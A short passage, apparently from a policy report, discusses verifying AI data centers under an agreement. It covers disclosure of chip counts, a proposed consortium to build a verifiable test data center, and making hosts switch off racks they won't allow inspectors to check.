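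What a host refuses to disclose also matters. The number of chips in a locked room is worth much less to a thief than model weights are, and almost every check depends on that number. A host may have a good reason to hide even the chip count, such as a military contract, but it should be able to explain privately to a neutral expert what harm disclosure would do. Outsiders cannot weigh vague references to national security against the need for the inspection.

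Security objections would be easier to test at a site with nothing to steal. IFP recommends that CAISI and the industry form a consortium to develop verification technology, provide hardware on which researchers can test it, and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data center. Developers could send security staff there to attack the taps and the sealed room and show which of their fears were justified. A developer that still rejected a safeguard after it withstood those attacks would need to explain what was different about its own site.

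An agreement can also make it expensive to use security as a pretext for refusing inspection. It could require a host to switch off any racks that it won't allow inspectors to check, either in person or in another way. If 100 racks hold 7,200 chips and each chip earns an assumed $2 an hour, switching them off costs about $346,000 a day in lost revenue. A host with a genuine secret could avoid most of that loss by accepting an alternative check, while a host hiding a training run would have to stop the run or expose it.
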